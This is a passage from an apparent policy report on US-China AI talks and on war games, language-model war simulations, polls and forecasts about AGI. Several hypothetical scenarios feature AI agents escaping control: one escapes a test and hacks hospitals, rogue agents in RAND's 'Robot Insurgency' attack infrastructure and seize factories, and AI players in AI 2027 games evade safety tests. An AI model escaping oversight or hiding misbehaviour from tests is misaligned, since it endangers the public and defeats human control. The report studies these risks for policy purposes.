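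Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy, not even the Lima statement, although no sane leader wants a computer to start a nuclear war. The commitment is still only a sentence, and neither side can inspect the other's nuclear command system. It also does not cover AI that only advises a president. Such a system, with a few minutes to interpret a radar signal, may have more influence on the decision than the person who formally makes it.

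The talks restarted slowly under Trump. In May 2026 he and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit, and proposed that each country notify the other of dangers. Lawmakers and AI executives wanted Trump to go further and seek a safety framework. Before the summit started, he ruled out negotiating any limits, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

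The visit did produce a written result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House published almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his new name for the technology, but China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The difference is a small reason for caution about relying on one side's account of what the other thinks.

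An incident channel could be valuable. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into Chinese hospitals, Chinese officials could take it for an attack, and a quick message might stop them from retaliating. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The US government could also pass on only what companies had told it. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after American jets shot down a Chinese balloon. During Xi's visit, the two armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", which might help if they finish it.

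Unofficial talks have done some of the preparatory work. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of discussions on AI with the Brookings Institution in Washington since 2019. Together they produced three reports on terminology. Shared definitions matter because officials cannot report "incidents" to each other until they agree on what counts as one.

### What rests on officials' accounts

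The most ambitious agreement, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, is also the least documented. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, that Trump and Xi had agreed to this. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination on AI safety and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention weapons or record any reply from Trump on the subject. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States did sign a joint declaration that day. Its text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises talks on reducing nuclear risks and does not mention AI.

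Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Xi had been asking for human control for three years and Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted regulations. But Bessent gave two versions of the agreement in one interview. In the first, a person takes part in any military decision an AI system makes. In the second, no "major military operation" begins without a person's involvement. The second is far weaker because a general could order an offensive and then leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets, and both countries could still say they had kept the agreement.

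It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. Korea JoongAng Daily said the phrase in the September documents probably referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, the dialogue consisted of a few sentences between the two presidents. By early December, neither government seemed to have announced a separate session.

Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Most of the American record since September fits that description. Nothing the two governments have written down or their officials have claimed limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

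## War games, model simulations, surveys and forecasts

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop a valuable AI system that its operators might be losing control of. Officials, researchers and executives have practised such decisions in games. Researchers have also put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of countries in simulated wars.

### Racing on a tabletop

Intelligence Rising is a game about an AI race. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical session, in which four teams spend four to five hours playing governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A facilitator decides what follows from each team's choices.

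The facilitators ran 43 games over four years, with almost 200 hours of play. They concluded that racing made the simulated world less stable, and that good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. International agreements came up often, as did doubts about whether they would hold.

These patterns are the facilitators' observations, so they cannot be used to estimate reliably how often teams raced, cooperated or nationalised a lab. The facilitators also controlled the consequences, so if races usually ended badly, that partly reflects their own beliefs about races.

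TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The increased risk was the moderator's estimate, and the narrower chip controls that the United States actually imposed have not led to an invasion.

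### Officials in a two-hour crisis

The "Day After AGI" exercises at RAND are much shorter. Ten to 16 players spend two hours on a two-stage crisis, often playing the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares security decisions for the American president. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

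*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. First, intelligence agencies warn that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI development or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

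Players who expected a lasting benefit from being first favoured an aggressive response, which officials could carry out only by cutting short the government's usual procedures. Those procedures are a large part of institutional caution, so if officials behaved the same way in office, the safeguards would be weakest when leaders thought AGI mattered most.

Even in this crisis, players often proposed alternatives to nationalisation, such as investment and looser energy rules. Some proposals included giving the labs secret government data. These measures would tie the companies more closely to the state but leave them privately owned.

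Another scenario, Robot Insurgency, deals directly with loss of control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of it in another *Infinite Potential* report. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world and seizing factories.

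In the first stage, players in every run tried to work out who had carried out the attack, because the best US responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. Players found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

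These players took loss of control seriously, but only after the organisers had told them it had happened. A real government would have to work this out for itself, possibly while some of its own officials were blaming China. The players thought the United States lacked the technical staff to do so quickly and might need help from the AI companies. A state that had absorbed those companies would have the experts, but it might also have built the agents, in which case its experts would be investigating their own project.

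Of the 50 players in the four groups, only 17 were current or former officials. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one group consisted entirely of people with government experience. The exercise is therefore weaker evidence about how officials would act than its setting suggests, although the players included former deputy secretaries.

### When the state has backed the developer

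In three European exercises, players had to act against a company that their own government had supported. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials in cabinet roles. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a publicly funded national champion, for large-scale cyberattacks.

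The officials found that restraining the developer would mean admitting that their government had failed to supervise it, and would damage an asset the country was counting on. They also had no independent way to measure the danger, so they relied on the developer's account. In the second stage, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, and the government lost most of its influence over events.

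This is some of the most relevant evidence on whether public ownership makes a state careful. The danger came from criminals, but the conflict of interest would be at least as strong if the model itself were misbehaving. A government that only funds a developer can blame the company for failures, but a government that owns the project would have nobody else to blame, so it would have reason both to prevent failures and to deny them.

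American lawmakers played a war game about AI-enabled cyberattacks in July 2026. Defense One (2026) quotes Representative Michael McCaul on the destruction that Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, could cause "if it's in the wrong hands". McCaul added that China was three to five months behind. This is one politician's remark, but its concern with who holds the model fits the focus on near-term threats that critics expect of a state developer.

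### The AI 2027 games

AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, also runs tabletop games that can last six hours or more. One player controls the AI systems, whose goals are drawn at random and may not match what people want.

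A participant has described two of these games. In "Plan A", the American president was unusually competent and unusually worried about losing control. The United States led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership had those qualities, the other players behaved as people normally expect them to, and the AI systems won easily.

China failed because it had little to offer a country that was ahead and did not fear its own AI. It could not even get Brazil to back its proposals. In the first game, by contrast, China had good reason to accept almost any deal the United States offered, because it would otherwise lose the race. In the second game, missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power, but this did not save the humans. Safety tests at the American labs missed the problem because they checked for flagrant misbehaviour,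 which the AI avoided.

One account of two games is weak evidence, and Kokotajlo thought the Chinese team could have been bolder. The team had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. But the contrast between the games suggests that the leading country's beliefs matter more than those of the country behind it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, a trailing country that keeps racing is often the obstacle to a pause.

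In both games, the organisers also chose which leader would be worried, though whether a real leader would be is the most uncertain part. The games therefore show what a worried leader might achieve, but not how likely a government is to have one.

### Language models in command

Researchers can run simulations with language models hundreds of times, which is rarely possible with officials. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) is an early example. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to a nuclear attack.

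All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested sometimes escalated unpredictably. They tended to build up their weapons in response to one another, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks, mostly with a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Some of the models' stated reasons resembled familiar arguments for deterrence and striking first.

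Those models are now very old. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) tested three much newer ones, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in games where two players led nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. Players announced what they intended to do before choosing their actions, so they could bluff.

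At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in all but one of the games (95 percent). Full-scale attacks on cities were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. When threatened, models escalated more often than they complied.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A race to AGI could create a similar sense of a last chance, much as in RAND's model of repeated restraint.

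These results do not show that governments would behave this way. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that senior players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Human leaders also have families and cities to lose in a real war, while a model has nothing at stake in a simulated one. Neither Rivera's game nor Payne's includes an AI system that might escape control, so they cannot show whether a model would treat that danger as more serious than a rival.

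Some researchers have compared models directly with people. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas had people from government, the armed forces, industry and universities decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis over Taiwan. In a 2024 study of a fictional crisis between the United States and China, they and several colleagues compared 214 national security experts, who played in teams, with language models that simulated such teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive. The simulated team members also agreed with one another far too readily, which is a serious flaw when simulating a government, where caution often depends on somebody objecting.

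An AI model can be a convincing opponent in a war game without making the choices the real country would make. In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an off-the-shelf AI system play the adversary against NATO defence attachés in an imaginary Arctic crisis. According to the institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), the aim was to see whether the system could credibly simulate a state. An attaché can judge whether a move is plausible, but nobody can check whether the real country would make it, because the conflict has not happened.

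The simulations are more useful as evidence of how models would behave as advisers, since armed forces already use language models for planning. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) substantially reduced escalation by making two simple, non-technical changes to the design of an earlier wargame study. A careful government could easily make such changes, but it would first have to check whether its models tend to escalate.

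### What the public and experts say

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept a delay. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute, published in October 2025, in which 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. According to the institute's summary, that figure includes people who never want anyone to build it. The result is worth checking against other polls because the institute is also a campaigning organization.

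Roussel and colleagues cite as support a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI posed risks to humanity. But the poll was about a different question, since people can believe AI poses such risks and still want their country to build it first.

A 2023 YouGov poll found that 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction, while about 60 percent supported a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some supporters evidently had reasons other than fear of extinction, or agreed because the question made a pause sound harmless. Neither figure shows how many people would still want a pause if China kept training such models.

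In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, about 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Because the question included this trade-off, the result is better evidence that people will accept slower development for the sake of caution. But "data security" covers ordinary privacy, and slower development does not necessarily mean losing to a rival.

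AI researchers disagree about how great the danger is. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 of them, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. The range is wide because different groups answered differently worded questions. The typical estimate for extinction was around 5 percent. The 15 percent risk in Roussel and colleagues' model is a judgement based on several surveys, none of which produced that number. With a lower figure, the model's outcome could change from a pause to a race.

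The opinions of officials would be more relevant than those of researchers, but meetings about AGI are a poor way to measure them. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought together two Democratic members of Congress and experts from RAND, industry and elsewhere. Participants broadly agreed that more autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability, and they discussed loss of control as well as misuse. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the report of a spring 2025 workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office, urged governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. People who attend such events already take the subject seriously, and they can agree that a risk exists without committing to slow down.

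### Forecasts of a government takeover

AI 2027 includes one of the more detailed forecasts of state-led development. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. The US government gains joint oversight of the leading American lab in late 2027 but leaves it in private hands. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that China had begun nationalising its AI research. AI 2027 presents its scenario as one plausible path, so a missed date is only weak evidence against it.

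Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project by 2027 or 2028 depends on much the same reasoning, that officials will step in once AI is powerful enough to alarm them. If AGI took until 2035, officials might step in then, and the dates would be wrong even though the explanation was right. A more useful forecast would estimate the chance of a government takeover within, say, a year of the first AI system that can do most of a lab's research.

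Forecasters would also have to define a government takeover, because writers describing largely the same events in 2026 disagree about whether nationalisation has begun. A question about who can stop a training run or block a release would be easier to settle than one about nationalisation.

### How well games predict real decisions

Officials do not always act on the results of a war game. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers took part in SIGMA II, a Pentagon war game about bombing North Vietnam. In the game, bombing failed to make the North give way, and the United States was drawn deeper into the war. Less than six months after the game, the United States began sustained bombing of the North.

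The same could happen with AI. A player who pauses a dangerous model gives up nothing, whereas a real director would have to face Congress, the president and colleagues who had spent years on the project. Games may therefore make people look more cautious than they would really be. They could also make people look less cautious, because players know that nobody will die and a two-hour session rewards quick, dramatic decisions, while a real government might take weeks to decide.

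People who accept invitations to these games are probably more worried about AGI than most of their colleagues, and a single forceful player can sway a whole group. Four or six runs of a scenario are too few to average out these effects. The games are most useful for learning what decisions depend on, such as who players think is responsible for an attack, and much less useful for estimating how often a government would decide one way or the other.

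The most useful study not yet done would be a randomised experiment with serving officials. Every player would receive the same ambiguous warning sign, like the one facing the imaginary director with a rival three months behind. Researchers would randomly assign half the players to run a national project that owned the model and half to run a private company that owned it, so a difference between the groups would come from the role and not from the kind of person who volunteered. The researchers could also vary the size of the lead. Players would write down their decisions privately before any discussion, so the researchers could see how much the group changed their minds.

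Such an experiment is feasible. If half of one group paused and 70 percent of the other did, researchers would need about 93 players in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A third *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises on an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants in total. At that rate, the basic comparison would take 16 exercises, far fewer than the hundreds RAND has already run.
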